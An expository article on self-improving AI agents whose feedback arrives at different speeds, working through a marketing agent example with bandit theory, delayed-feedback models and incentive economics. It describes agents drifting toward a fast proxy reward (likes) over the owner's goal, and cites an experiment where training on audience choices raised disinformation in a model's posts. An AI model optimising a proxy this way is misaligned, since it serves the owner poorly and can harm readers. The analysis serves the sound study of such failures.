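# Self-Improving Agents That Learn from Fast Engagement Signals and Slow Outcomes

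## An agent whose feedback arrives at different speeds

A self-improving agent is a software system that acts, receives feedback on its actions, and uses that feedback to change how it acts later. Most current ones combine a large language model (a neural network that produces text) with memory, tools and instructions. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, ask, among other things, that the changes come from the agent's own experience and that they last, so a model that obeys a new instruction for only one conversation has not improved itself. They treat full autonomy, with no human intervention, as an aspiration rather than the current norm.

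Feedback on a single action often arrives at different times. An agent that writes advertisements or recommends podcasts gets some reactions almost immediately and others weeks later, and the later ones are often the ones its owner cares about. The time between an action and its feedback is called latency, and feedback that arrives through several channels with different latencies is called mixed-latency feedback. It is difficult to handle because the agent keeps revising itself before the later feedback arrives.

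Suppose an agent's job is to sell a $100 product on a social network. It writes ten posts a day. Likes come in within an hour, sign-ups for a free trial within two days, and sales mostly within thirty days. Every night the agent reviews the new results and revises its strategy. On the first night it has likes for nearly all ten posts, perhaps a sign-up or two, and probably no sales. By the time most of the sales from the first day's posts are in, it has revised its strategy thirty times and written three hundred posts.

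This timetable is common. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. The participants said a typical experiment lasts three days to three months, and all agreed that platforms care most about outcomes too slow for such experiments to measure.

### One turn of the loop

The nightly revision is one turn of a self-improvement loop, in which an agent acts, collects feedback and changes itself. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) describes a pattern that many such systems share: analyse, propose, gate. The marketing agent's loop runs as follows.

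1. The agent publishes the day's posts under its current strategy and logs each of them.
2. At night it collects whatever feedback has arrived, on today's posts and on older ones.
3. It analyses the log and notices, say, that posts opening with a joke got three times as many likes.
4. It proposes a change: open with a joke.
5. A gate compares the changed version with the current one and keeps whichever scores higher.
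6. The winner writes tomorrow's posts, and so determines what tomorrow's feedback will be about.

In the systems that Yin and colleagues study, the gate runs both versions on the same validation tasks and accepts the candidate only if it gets more of them right. That works because the tasks have known answers, which the marketing agent doesn't have for its posts. It could hold its proposals until the sales are in, but if it decides tonight, likes are the only score it has for nearly every post. Even a proper validation set doesn't fully protect against bad updates. Yin and colleagues warn that repeated adaptation to one evaluation signal can produce updates that look better on that signal without being better.

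Gao and colleagues write the update as

$$\Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \tau_j, r_j),$$

where $\Pi_j$ is the agent at turn $j$, $\tau_j$ is the record of what it observed and did, and $r_j$ is the feedback. The notation pairs each record with one piece of feedback, as though all of it were in when the update runs. For the marketing agent $r_j$ is a fragment on night $j$ and keeps growing for a month.

### What the loop can change

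In *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide an agent into a model and a harness. The harness is the memory, tools, skills, prompts and workflows around the model. They say that the agent evolves when either part changes. Most changes a marketing agent could make to itself fall into four kinds.

The agent could change its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Cursor, a programming software company, does this with its coding model Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current version, turns the users' responses into reward signals, and adjusts all the weights. Cursor then runs the new version through test suites to catch regressions and deploys it if the results are good. One cycle takes about five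 hours, and users mostly react within an hour of an edit, so the feedback arrives well within the cycle. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly trains personal agents from users' corrections and repeated questions.

An agent's stored memory can change while its weights stay frozen. *From Memory to Skills* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that logs each step of a task, generalises recurring steps into procedures, and promotes a procedure to a reusable skill once its estimated gain is positive. The system uses the agent's own reflections, which are available at most steps but may be wrong, and feedback at the end of the task, which is more reliable but late and sparse. The reflections only determine how much of the final score each step receives, so a step in a task that scored zero gets no value, even if the agent rated it highly. Anthropic's *New in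 Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced "dreaming", a scheduled process, closer in timing to the nightly revision, that reviews past sessions and curates the agent's memories.

A third option is to change the agent's written instructions. *SkillOpt* (2026) trains a guidance document. One model edits the document, another model works from it, and an edit is kept only if it passes validation on held-out tasks. The method came first or tied for first in all 52 combinations of benchmark, model and execution mode in its evaluation. Those are strong results for settings where a score is available on demand. A marketing agent would need validation for open-ended tasks, which *SkillOpt* leaves to future work.

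An agent can also leave its components unchanged and adjust only how often it picks each of a set of strategies. Abboud, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences*, built agents that use Thompson sampling to choose the timing, channel, tone and offer of an app's messages. For each option, the agent keeps a probability distribution over how well that option works. It draws one value from each distribution and uses the option with the highest draw, so it still occasionally tries options it knows little about. The reward is a weighted sum of events such as clicks, page views and purchases. An event gets more weight the more strongly it is associated with a goal event, such as a purchase, within a fixed window afterwards. Its weight also decays exponentially with the time since the message. This decay is reasonable because a purchase three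 weeks later may have little to do with the message, but it builds a preference for fast feedback into the reward.

All four changes alter the agent's policy, which is the explicit or learned rule it uses to choose actions. Gao and colleagues formally define a policy as a function from an observation to probabilities over the next action, and they count the model, prompt and memory among its parameters. Under this definition, rewriting a prompt changes the policy just as retraining does.

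Two more terms come from the theory of bandits, which studies repeated choice among options of unknown value. Exploration is trying actions that do not look best at present in order to learn about them. Regret is the total outcome lost by not having chosen the best action from the start. If $\mu^*$ is the average outcome of the best action and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the action taken at step $t$, regret after $T$ steps is

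$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}).$$

Suppose posts that open with a joke bring in an average of $8 in sales each, and plain product demonstrations bring in $20. An agent that spends its first thirty days making 300 joke posts has a regret of 300 × $12 = $3,600. The regret is the same even if the jokes get many likes, because it counts only sales.

### Four properties of feedback

A fast signal is feedback that arrives soon after nearly every action, such as likes. The slow outcome is the result the owner wants from the agent, here revenue, which comes late, rarely or never. A proxy is any measure that someone uses in place of the outcome they want. The labels "fast" and "slow" each cover several properties that do not always occur together.

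| Signal | Latency | How often it arrives | Noise | Closeness to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | within an hour | for nearly every post | low once a few dozen posts are in | distant |
| Trial sign-ups | within two days | for some posts | moderate | nearer |
| Sales | mostly within thirty days | for few posts | high | nearest |

A feedback signal can arrive quickly and still be rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Hearts come quickly, but most replies never get one, and the paper calls the signal inherently sparse. Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information that can follow an agent's action, evaluations of how well the action went and corrections that indicate what the agent should have done differently. Both can arrive in the same user message, and so with the same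 latency, but corrections are much rarer.

Slow outcomes can also be noisy, and waiting does not remove the noise. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) examined 262 past experiments at the retailer Zalando and found that real differences between the experiments accounted for 10.4% of the variation in their measured effects on the company's main long-run metric. The rest was sampling error, which shrinks with more customers. This figure comes from one company's archive, and Provenzano mentions an earlier simulation study calibrated to shares above 97%, so it does not carry over to other firms. But it shows that an outcome can be a poor guide even after it arrives. If the marketing agent waits a month and then finds two sales for one strategy and three for another, it has learned very little about which strategy is better.

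Closeness to the goal tends to be what one gives up for the other three. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports an inverse relation, across experiments, between how readily a proxy detects an effect in the short term and how well it tracks the long-term metric. Jackson and colleagues expect the same exchange from the other end: as coding agents take on longer tasks, feedback will become "less frequent but also crisper", because the user will be judging a finished piece of work. (Tasks with automatic checks, as in mathematics and some programming, can escape the trade-off.)

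In one field trial, the agents' effect on engagement was a very poor guide to the size of their effect on conversions. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) followed agents of the Abboud type for eleven months, in a randomised trial on 8.8 million lapsed users of a delivery app. In the first four months, while marketers actively supplied material, days on which a user opened the app from a notification rose by 65.3% over the control group. Days with a conversion, such as an order, rose by 0.3%, give or take 0.24. In the seven months when the agents ran alone, the rise in conversion days was 0.2%, give or take 0.27, which is compatible with no effect. Better messages will always raise opens by a larger percentage, because only a notification can produce an open of that kind, while people order dinner for many reasons. The gap doesn't show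 that the agents chased opens at the expense of orders, since orders did not fall and conversions were part of the reward. Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler work for the vendor.

### Three problems that resemble this one

When delay is the only problem, the agent has one good signal that arrives late. *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) gives a regret that grows like $\sqrt{(K+d)T}$ for $K$ options, a fixed delay of $d$ steps and $T$ steps in all, leaving out logarithmic factors. With five strategies and a delay of 300 posts, $K+d$ is 305 instead of 5, which makes the rate about eight times as large. Regret per post still shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, so the delay slows the learner but does not mislead it. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) includes a learner of this kind in its simulations of podcast recommendation at Spotify. This learner waits sixty days for the full record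 of a user's listening before it counts the result. It learns more slowly than one that uses the early days of listening, but it has no competing measure that could lead it to recommend the wrong podcasts.

Sparse reward means a single reliable signal that comes rarely. A coding agent that takes two hundred steps and then passes or fails a test gets only one bit of information about all of those steps, and a weak agent may almost never pass. Latency is hardly a problem here, since the result may arrive within minutes.

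Sometimes the signal is a bad proxy, but nobody has a better one. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* that the quality of open-ended dialogue or creative writing is subjective and hard to quantify, so human preferences are often the closest thing to a well-defined objective. Waiting for a slower signal doesn't help an agent judge a poem if no later fact will settle whether the poem was good.

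Jiang and colleagues' own work is closer to the marketing agent's. They trained a model at Meta to write advertisements, using past click-through rates (clicks per view) as the reward. They acknowledge in a footnote that click-through rate is a proxy for the true goal, the purchase rate, and say they used clicks because purchases are so sparse that their rate is far noisier. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, the model raised click-through by 6.7% compared with a model that had only imitated good advertisements. They describe this as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but that follows only if the extra clicks led to purchases at about the usual rate, and the trial mainly measured clicks, views and the number of advertisements and variations. Meta's model learned from historical data rather than in a nightly loop, and the stated reason for using clicks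 was noise rather than delay. But in both cases a measure closer to the true goal exists, or would if someone recorded it, and the agent has already changed its behaviour in response to a quicker one. The marketing agent can distinguish two strategies by likes after far fewer posts than by sales, and it may drop the one with fewer likes before that strategy's sales come in. Whether agents in fact learn better from outcomes than from approval is a separate, empirical question.

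"Better" is also relative. This agent's slow outcome is revenue because that is what the owner asked for, but revenue is itself a proxy for what the owner wants, presumably a business that still has customers in five years. Participants in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues thought short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs, but one exception they named was "hyper monetization" in games, which raises revenue at first and lowers it later because players leave. Society's interests are wider than the owner's and include effects that sales figures don't measure even in the long run, such as whether buyers are better off for having spent $100 and how ten promotional posts a day change the network for people who read them and buy nothing.

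## How the fast signal takes over

Suppose the marketing agent is choosing between two styles of post. Provocative posts, which pick an argument with the reader, average 50 likes each and bring in one sale per 100 posts. Product demonstrations average 10 likes each and bring in three sales per 100. (Sales are scarcer here than in the joke-post example that illustrated regret.) The owner wants sales, so the agent ought to end up making demonstrations. A short argument says that it will end up making provocative posts:

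1. The fast signal covers nearly every action. By the evening, every post has a count of likes.
2. The loop updates on whatever has arrived.
3. The two signals rank the actions differently.
4. Each update changes which actions the agent tries next.

The agent's first revisions therefore favour the style that gets the most likes. After that it makes few demonstrations. Since only demonstrations can provide evidence of how well they sell, the agent gathers little evidence against the ranking it learned from likes, and keeps it. This can happen even if the agent reads its data correctly and the owner doesn't care about likes.

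### Why the weights don't help at first

The obvious reply is to make sales count for much more than likes. One revision of the strategy can be written as

$$g = w_f g_f + w_s g_s,$$

where $g_f$ is the change that the fast signal favours, $g_s$ is the change that the slow outcome favours, and $w_f$ and $w_s$ are the weights the owner has put on them. On the first night there are no sales, so $g_s$ is empty and $g = w_f g_f$. Any positive $w_f$ then gives the same direction. A smaller weight means a smaller step towards provocative posts, and $w_s$ has nothing to multiply.

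Say the owner counts one sale as worth 5,000 likes. With complete data, the average provocative post is worth 50 + 0.01 × 5,000 = 100 points and the average demonstration 10 + 0.03 × 5,000 = 160, so the weights are right. On the first night the scores are 50 and 10. (Weights can also be plain wrong. Demonstrations trail by 40 likes and lead by 0.02 sales, so a sale has to be worth more than 2,000 likes before they win at all. An owner who picks 1,000, which sounds generous, has asked for provocative posts however long the agent waits.)

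A small $w_f$ might slow the drift, but some training methods cancel its effect. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines a common method for training language models on several rewards at once. The method generates a group of responses to one prompt, adds up the rewards of each response, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. With two responses, totals of 0 and 1 become −0.71 and 0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2. So if likes are the only reward that differs within the group, their weight cancels, and a weight of 0.01 produces the same update as a weight of 1. The alternative that *GDPO* proposes normalises each reward separately before weighting it, then normalises the total across the whole batch. The weight therefore still cancels, apart from the effect of a tiny constant, if likes are the only reward that differs within any group in the batch.

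Liu and colleagues also found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often maximises the easy one regardless of the weights. They address this by making the easy reward conditional on the hard one, so that an answer might get credit for brevity only if it is also correct. The marketing agent could likewise count likes only on posts that have sold something. This would work once the sales records were complete, but on the first night nearly every post would score zero, so the loop would in effect have to wait for sales data. In the experiments, both rewards were available as soon as the model finished its response, so the results are evidence about differences in difficulty but provide little evidence about delay.

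### Five posts against 390

How much sooner can the agent tell the styles apart by likes than by sales? Assume that likes vary from post to post with a standard deviation of 30 in both styles. After $n$ posts of each, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is $30\sqrt{2/n}$. For the true difference of 40 likes to equal two standard errors,

$$40 = 2 \times 30\sqrt{2/n}, \qquad n = 4.5.$$

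Five posts of each style are enough, which is one day's work. For sales, treat each post as selling either one unit or none. The variance per post is then 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 for provocative posts and 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291 for demonstrations, and the condition becomes

$$0.02 = 2\sqrt{\frac{0.0099 + 0.0291}{n}}, \qquad n = 390.$$

At ten posts a day, split equally between the two kinds, publishing 390 of each takes 78 days, and the last sales can take up to thirty more days to come in. Both figures are optimistic, because a measured difference will fall short of two standard errors about half the time, but their ratio is what matters.

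But the agent doesn't keep equal shares. If after the first day it gives demonstrations 5% of its posts, or one every two days, the remaining 385 demonstrations take 770 days, or about two years. The agent could stop somewhat earlier, because by then it knows the sales rate of provocative posts precisely and about 300 demonstrations would be enough, but that would still take about twenty months, including the wait. Over 770 days it publishes about 7,300 provocative posts and loses 0.02 sales on each, for a total of 146 sales, or $14,600. An equal-shares test would have lost about 11 sales, including those lost during the final month of waiting.

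The few sales that come in can seem to confirm that provocative posts work better. In a typical month the agent makes 285 provocative posts, which bring in about three sales, and 15 demonstrations, which bring in one sale every two months or so. If it totals sales by style, provocative posts lead by six to one. Dividing by the number of posts corrects this in the long run but not reliably in the short run. There is an 86% chance that none of the first five demonstrations will ever lead to a sale, and until a demonstration does, that style scores 10 points and the provocative one about 100, even with the correct weights.

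### Delay alone is not the cause

It is tempting to blame all this on the month's delay. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out what delay costs a learner that has only one signal. In their stochastic setting, the results of each action are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change. They take an ordinary bandit algorithm and put a queue between it and the world. When the algorithm picks an action and the queue holds an unused result for that action, the algorithm receives the result immediately and picks again. If the queue is empty, the system keeps repeating the action in the real world until a result for it arrives. The algorithm inside therefore never experiences any delay, and the only price is the surplus repetitions. That gives the bound

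$$\mathbb{E}[R_n] \le \mathbb{E}[R_n^{\text{base}}] + \sum_i \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[G^*_{i,n}],$$

where $R_n^{\text{base}}$ is the regret of the same algorithm without delay, $\Delta_i$ is how much worse action $i$ is than the best one, and $G^*_{i,n}$ is the largest number of results for action $i$ that are outstanding at any one time.

For the marketing agent, $\Delta$ is 0.02 sales and at most 300 posts are outstanding, so a month's delay adds at most six sales to its regret in total, however long the agent runs. The agent would still need 390 posts if every sale arrived within the hour, because sales are rare.

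The bound assumes that delays are independent of outcomes and that the averages stay constant. Sales fit the first assumption poorly, because a sale eventually shows up in the log and a non-sale never does. In adversarial problems, where results may change in any way, Joulani and colleagues find that delay multiplies the regret. For an algorithm whose regret grows with the square root of time, a delay of 300 posts raises their bound by a factor of about 17. The tighter rate from Esposito and colleagues, with its factor of eight, also allows adversarial losses. These are upper limits, and Joulani and colleagues acknowledge that they lack matching lower bounds for bandits. Regret per post still goes to zero in both settings, but not for an agent that has settled on the wrong style.

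Seeing likes early doesn't make the fast signal take over either. Esposito and colleagues analyse a learner that observes some state right after each action and the loss only later. If fixed probabilities link states to losses, regret grows like $\sqrt{(K + \min\{|S|, d\})T}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $|S|$ is the number of possible states. With five strategies ($K = 5$), a delay of 300 posts ($d = 300$) and three states (ignored, liked, signed up), the sum in parentheses is 8, compared with 305 without the early observations. If no stable link exists, the early observations don't improve the rate, but they don't worsen it. In this model the learner uses the early observation only as information about the loss, not as part of the score.

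Counting the fast signal as reward causes the damage, and people build loops that way. *Thompson Sampling for Agent Learning* describes a coding agent with a script that runs after each session and checks whether the session produced commits (saved changes to the code), pull requests (proposals to merge such changes) or completed tasks. The yes-or-no result is the reward. If someone reverts the commit a week later, the session has already been rewarded.

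### How often the rankings conflict

The premise that the two signals disagree is the weakest one when stated as a general claim. Participants in the platform workshop that Sigerson and colleagues described thought the signals rarely had opposite signs. If demonstrations got more likes as well as more sales, the fast signal would lead the agent to the right style in a day and save it three months.

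There is a theoretical argument that enough optimisation makes conflict between the fast signal and the slow outcome nearly inevitable. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about a world with limited resources and several valuable features, where a proxy counts only some of those features. As an optimiser approaches the proxy's maximum, every omitted feature falls to its lowest possible value, because any resources still devoted to it could raise the proxy instead.

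Neth shows that maximising a proxy needn't do harm. In one of his examples the features are happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, the constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, true value is $x + y$, and the proxy is $x$ alone. Maximising the proxy leads to about $x = 4.25$ and $y = 0$. True value falls from 6 to 4.25 for someone who starts with 3 of each feature, but rises from 4 to 4.25 for someone who starts with 2 of each. In another example the constraint is $x + y \le 5$, true value is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $y$, and putting everything into $y$ maximises both. Whether maximising the proxy does harm depends on the starting point, on how far the neglected features can fall, and on how much of them is given up for each gain in the proxy. A marketing agent that began with posts nobody read might well gain sales by chasing likes at first, and lose them only later.

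Experiments give a mixed picture too. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, on the immediate choices and stated reasons of a simulated audience. Another model played twenty personas, each of which read two competing messages and picked one. After training, Qwen's social-media posts beat those of its untrained version in 57.5% of comparisons, and Llama's did so in 52.4%. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama. Llama's fall was an exception, as harmful behaviour increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across all the tasks, but it means that the same feedback can have opposite side effects in different models. El and Zou also asked people to compare sales descriptions, and they preferred the trained model's in 56.2% of cases. The experiment is good evidence that training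 on immediate choices changes the content of messages, but it doesn't show whether the winning messages lose sales, because it didn't measure purchases, returns or later trust.

### Why the losing style stays untried

When an agent changes strategy, it also changes what it tries next, and it can stop collecting any evidence about the options it drops. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, study a learner that always picks the option with the best current estimate. Suppose it tries each of two options once, and by bad luck the better one gives no reward while the worse one gives some. The learner never tries the better option again. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) notes in a proof that an option's score doesn't change while the learner isn't selecting it, so the better option's score stays at zero.

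Slivkins and colleagues give an exact condition for escape. The greedy learner succeeds from any starting data only if knowing the true average of an inferior option is enough to prove that it is inferior. If the marketing agent knew that the best style on this network sells at least two units per 100 posts, it could rule out provocative posts after measuring a rate of one per 100, without further demonstrations. Without such knowledge, there is a possible world, which they call a decoy, where provocative posts sell at the same rate as they actually do but are the best style. The learner then has some chance of staying with the inferior option forever, in which case its regret grows in proportion to time. They stress that this chance may be very small.

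Their learner has a single reward that measures the real goal, and it gets stuck through bad luck. An agent rewarded with likes can get stuck without bad luck, because provocative posts really do get more likes and more data only make it surer of this. For the same reason, ordinary exploration offers little protection. After the first day, if likes have come in at their averages, Thompson sampling on likes would pick a demonstration for about 2% of posts, less than the 5% in the example. Once the agent has a good estimate of the average for provocative posts, this falls to about one post in 700.

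### When the takeover fails

The fast signal may not take over if one of these premises is false. If it ranks the agent's options the same way the slow outcome does, learning from it favors the same options. If the fast signal is rare, like the heart emoji on chatbot replies, it gives the agent less data to learn from before slow outcomes arrive.

An owner can also protect exploration by reserving a share of posts for it that the agent can't reduce in response to likes. If that share is 5%, the agent still needs nearly two years to detect the difference in sales. At 20%, it would need about six months. The section on giving the slow outcome the final say covers how to reserve exploration.

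The loop can also wait to score each post until its thirty days are up. Likes then never enter the score. In a stable market, waiting loses the six sales from the bound above, but in an unstable one the agent will always be a month behind. *Impatient Bandits*, described in a later section, takes a middle course. It forecasts the slow outcome from early signals and tracks the forecast's uncertainty so that the learner doesn't commit too soon.

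### Paying for the measured task

Economists have studied a version of this problem in the design of pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages even when good measures of output exist. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. A teacher divides effort between teaching basic skills, which the tests measure, and encouraging qualities they don't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

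Call the two efforts $t_1$ and $t_2$. They cost the teacher $C(t_1, t_2)$ and benefit the school by $B(t_1, t_2)$. The school observes only $x = t_1 + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$, and pays a wage of $\alpha x + \beta$. The teacher dislikes risk to a degree $r$. If the teacher puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate of pay for test scores is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\, C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}.$$

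The subscripts are derivatives, so $B_1$ is the gain from a little more effort on basic skills, and $C_{12}$ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. The denominator contains the traditional reason for weak incentives, which is that noisy measures expose the worker to risk. The numerator contains the new reason, which is that some of the effort the bonus attracts comes out of the unmeasured task when the tasks compete for effort and $C_{12}$ is positive. If creative thinking is worth three times as much as basic skills at the margin and $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is one third, the numerator is zero and so is the best bonus. If the tasks help each other, $C_{12}$ is negative and the school should pay more for test scores than it otherwise would.

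In a second version of the model, a building contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and working carefully, which the homeowner can't. The job is worthless without any care, and the contractor will do a certain amount of work without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best linear pay scheme is then a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. With any bonus for punctuality, the contractor would put all their attention into finishing on time. Under a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't care how their attention is divided, so they are willing to divide it as the homeowner asks.

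For the marketing agent, likes are the test score. Rewarding them makes every demonstration expensive, because it gives up likes the agent could have had, and while no sales are in, reducing that expense is the only incentive for demonstrations that the owner can offer. The analogy breaks at an important point, though. The teacher weighs the bonus against the rising cost of effort, so a smaller bonus produces a milder distortion. The basic loop has no such cost. Halving $w_f$ halves the step and leaves the destination where it was, and only setting it to zero makes a real difference. (Training methods that penalise a model for moving away from its original version do supply a kind of cost, and with them a smaller weight can help.)

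Setting $w_f$ to zero corresponds to the fixed wage, and it relies on the agent doing decent work without a reward. The loop then changes nothing until sales arrive, so until then the agent is only as good as its starting strategy. That may be enough for a capable language model with clear instructions, but an agent that has to discover what sells again needs 390 posts of each style. It still has an advantage over the teacher's employer, because sales are eventually measured.

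### A coding agent that counted commits

Bob, a self-improving coding agent, is a small real example, described in posts that the agent writes about its own operation. A new session starts every thirty minutes, and in each one Bob picks some work and does it. *How Bob's Lessons Self-Correct* (Bob, 2026) reports 2,058 sessions by April 2026. A script quickly grades each session from what it produced, and Thompson sampling uses the grades to choose kinds of work, models and stored lessons for later sessions.

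Bob (2026) explains in *Beyond Commit Counting* that for months a session's grade was mostly a count of commits, with a penalty for errors. A session that caught a critical bug while reviewing someone else's code made no commit, so it scored the same as a session that did nothing.

*When Your Bandit Stops Exploring* (Bob, 2026) describes an even cruder reward, used to choose between kinds of work. A session scored 1 if it produced any commit or other deliverable and 0 if it didn't. About 85% of sessions scored 1. Five of the six kinds of work had estimated success rates between 0.89 and 0.97, which gave the agent little reason to prefer one to another. The sixth, work across several repositories, had a rate of 0.62. Bob then replayed 737 past sessions with a finer reward that counted deliverables and subtracted points for blockers, interruptions and unfinished work, and much of the ranking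 reversed. Work across repositories rose to second place, at 0.50, and coding fell from 0.94 to last place, at 0.33. The comparison is loose, since the live figure of 0.62 rested on few observations and nothing establishes that the new ranking is correct.

The session grade also changed later in March 2026. A merged pull request now counts as 1.5 commits, a submitted one as 1.2, repairing a failing automated build as 0.8 and closing an issue as 0.4. Bob tried the new grade on 35 old sessions. Seven of them contained merged pull requests or build repairs, and their grades rose by 0.05 to 0.11. In ten further sessions that the agent had labelled good or bad, the scores all matched the labels. However, the sample is small, and the labels came from the same agent whose grading was being tested.

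In May a related fault affected monitoring sessions, which check for problems and often rightly find none. *818 Sessions Penalized for Doing Nothing Wrong* (2026) reports that 818 sessions of under a minute had an average grade of 0.14, and that low grades were leading the sampler to choose monitoring less often. The fix raised the grade of a clean check from 0.25 to 0.35. The title is overstated, because if a clean check scored 0.25 under the old formula, an average of 0.14 means that many of the 818 sessions were not clean checks. The sessions that were clean checks still fit the argument, since a low score on the fast signal was followed by fewer attempts.

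None of these posts estimates how much useful work was lost because of the old grades. The new grades still consist of events that a script can read when a session ends. A merged pull request is closer to working software than a commit is, but Bob says the grade leaves out, among other things, the quality of a review and the value of unblocking other tasks. Both show up only in later work, if at all.

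## What an agent learns from missing outcomes

Some of Bob's old grades were low because the session achieved nothing, and others because the script couldn't detect what the session had achieved when it ended. The marketing agent's log is ambiguous in the same way. Nearly every post has a zero in the sales column, which can mean at least four things.

| Why the log has no sale | Example | What the loop wrongly infers |
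|---|---|---|
| The sale is not in yet | A reader starts a trial today and pays in two weeks | This post doesn't sell |
| Sales are too rare for the sample | A style that sells three units per 100 posts sells none in its first 20 | This style doesn't sell, or sells no better than the others |
| The sale occurred, but nobody traced it to the post | A reader sees the post on a phone and later types the shop's address into a laptop | This post had no effect |
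| Nobody measures the outcome | A provocative post puts off a reader who would have bought next year | This post cost nothing |

A sale can be missing from the sales column for four reasons that look the same there. The first is that the sale is censored, which in statistics means it may still occur but hasn't been observed yet. Waiting is enough to reveal a censored sale. If sales are rare, the agent has to publish more posts to observe them, and if they happen but aren't traced, it needs better records. If the outcome isn't measured, it won't appear in the log however long the agent runs.

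### The tie at zero

Suppose the agent has published 20 provocative posts and 20 demonstrations, and has waited until every sale is in. Provocative posts still sell one unit per 100 and demonstrations three. The chance that neither style has sold anything is

$$0.99^{20} \times 0.97^{20} = 0.82 \times 0.54 = 0.44.$$

When that happens, the two styles have the same sales score and differ only by 40 likes per post, so provocative posts win for any positive weight on likes. The weights made no difference on the first night because the sales hadn't arrived, and they make no difference here even though all the data has.

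An owner might use likes as a tie-breaker, so that the agent compares sales first and looks at likes only if sales are equal. With 20 posts of each style, sales are equal about half the time. Demonstrations have higher sales in 39% of cases and provocative posts in 10%. Provocative posts get more likes and so win the ties, which means the agent chooses demonstrations 39% of the time. If it broke ties with a coin flip instead, it would choose them 64% of the time. Likes would be a better tie-breaker than a coin if they ranked the styles the way sales do, but the agent doesn't yet have the sales data to learn whether they do.

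Twenty posts without a sale carry a little information. Such a run is 1.5 times as likely for a style that sells one unit per 100 posts as for one that sells three, and it is good evidence against a rate above about 14 per 100. But if both styles have this record, the agent can't yet rank them. Thompson sampling on sales alone would give them equal shares of the next posts, because styles with identical records have identical distributions. The chance that neither style has sold anything falls below 5% after 74 posts of each, which takes 15 days of posting plus the wait for the last sales. To measure the difference between the styles, the agent needs 390 posts of each.

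### When "not yet" counts as "no"

Advertising companies had to deal with late sales well before anyone built agents from language models. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, considers purchases that can come up to a month after a user sees an advertisement. He models whether the user will ever buy separately from how long a purchase takes if there is one.

Let $p$ be the chance that a post eventually sells something and $m$ the average delay of a sale. Assume that delays follow an exponential distribution, which means that a sale still to come is equally likely to arrive tomorrow however long it has already taken. A post with no sale after time $e$ either will never sell, which has probability $1-p$, or will sell later than $e$, which has probability $p\,e^{-e/m}$ (the first $e$ in that expression is the mathematical constant). Writing the exponential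 as exp to avoid the clash,

$$P(\text{no sale by time } e) = 1 - p + p\exp(-e/m).$$

For the marketing agent, take $m$ to be ten days, which puts 95% of sales within thirty days. Demonstrations have $p = 0.03$. If the agent checks them on day 3, the share that has sold is

$$0.03 \times (1 - \exp(-3/10)) = 0.0078,$$

or about 0.8 sales per 100 posts. Old provocative posts, whose sales are all in, show one per 100. The agent would conclude that the style that sells three times as well is the worse one. Demonstrations of a single age overtake after about four days, but a trial contains posts of every age. If the agent made demonstrations for a week and then compared, they would still show only 0.84 sales per 100. Any new style starts with this handicap, because its posts are younger than those of the style it has to beat.

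Comparing posts of the same age removes the handicap if both styles have the same delay. On day 3, provocative posts would have 0.26 sales per 100 and demonstrations 0.78, the correct ratio. But if provocative posts sell on impulse, after two days on average, while buyers who watch a demonstration think about it for fifteen, the day-3 figures are 0.78 for provocative posts and 0.54 for demonstrations, and the comparison is wrong again.

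Chapelle's formula gives an unsold post more weight as it ages. For a post published a moment ago, the chance of no sale is 1 whatever $p$ is, so the post has no influence on the estimate of $p$. For a very old post, the chance is $1-p$, and the post counts as a full failure. On day 3, an unsold demonstration still has a 2.2% chance of eventually selling, down from 3% at the start, and by day 30 the chance is 0.15%. If all the posts have the same age and the agent knows $m$, the best estimate of $p$ is the observed sales rate divided by the share of eventual sales expected by that age. On day 3 that share is 26%, so an observed rate of 0.78 sales per 100 gives an estimate of 0.78 / 0.26 = 3 sales per 100.

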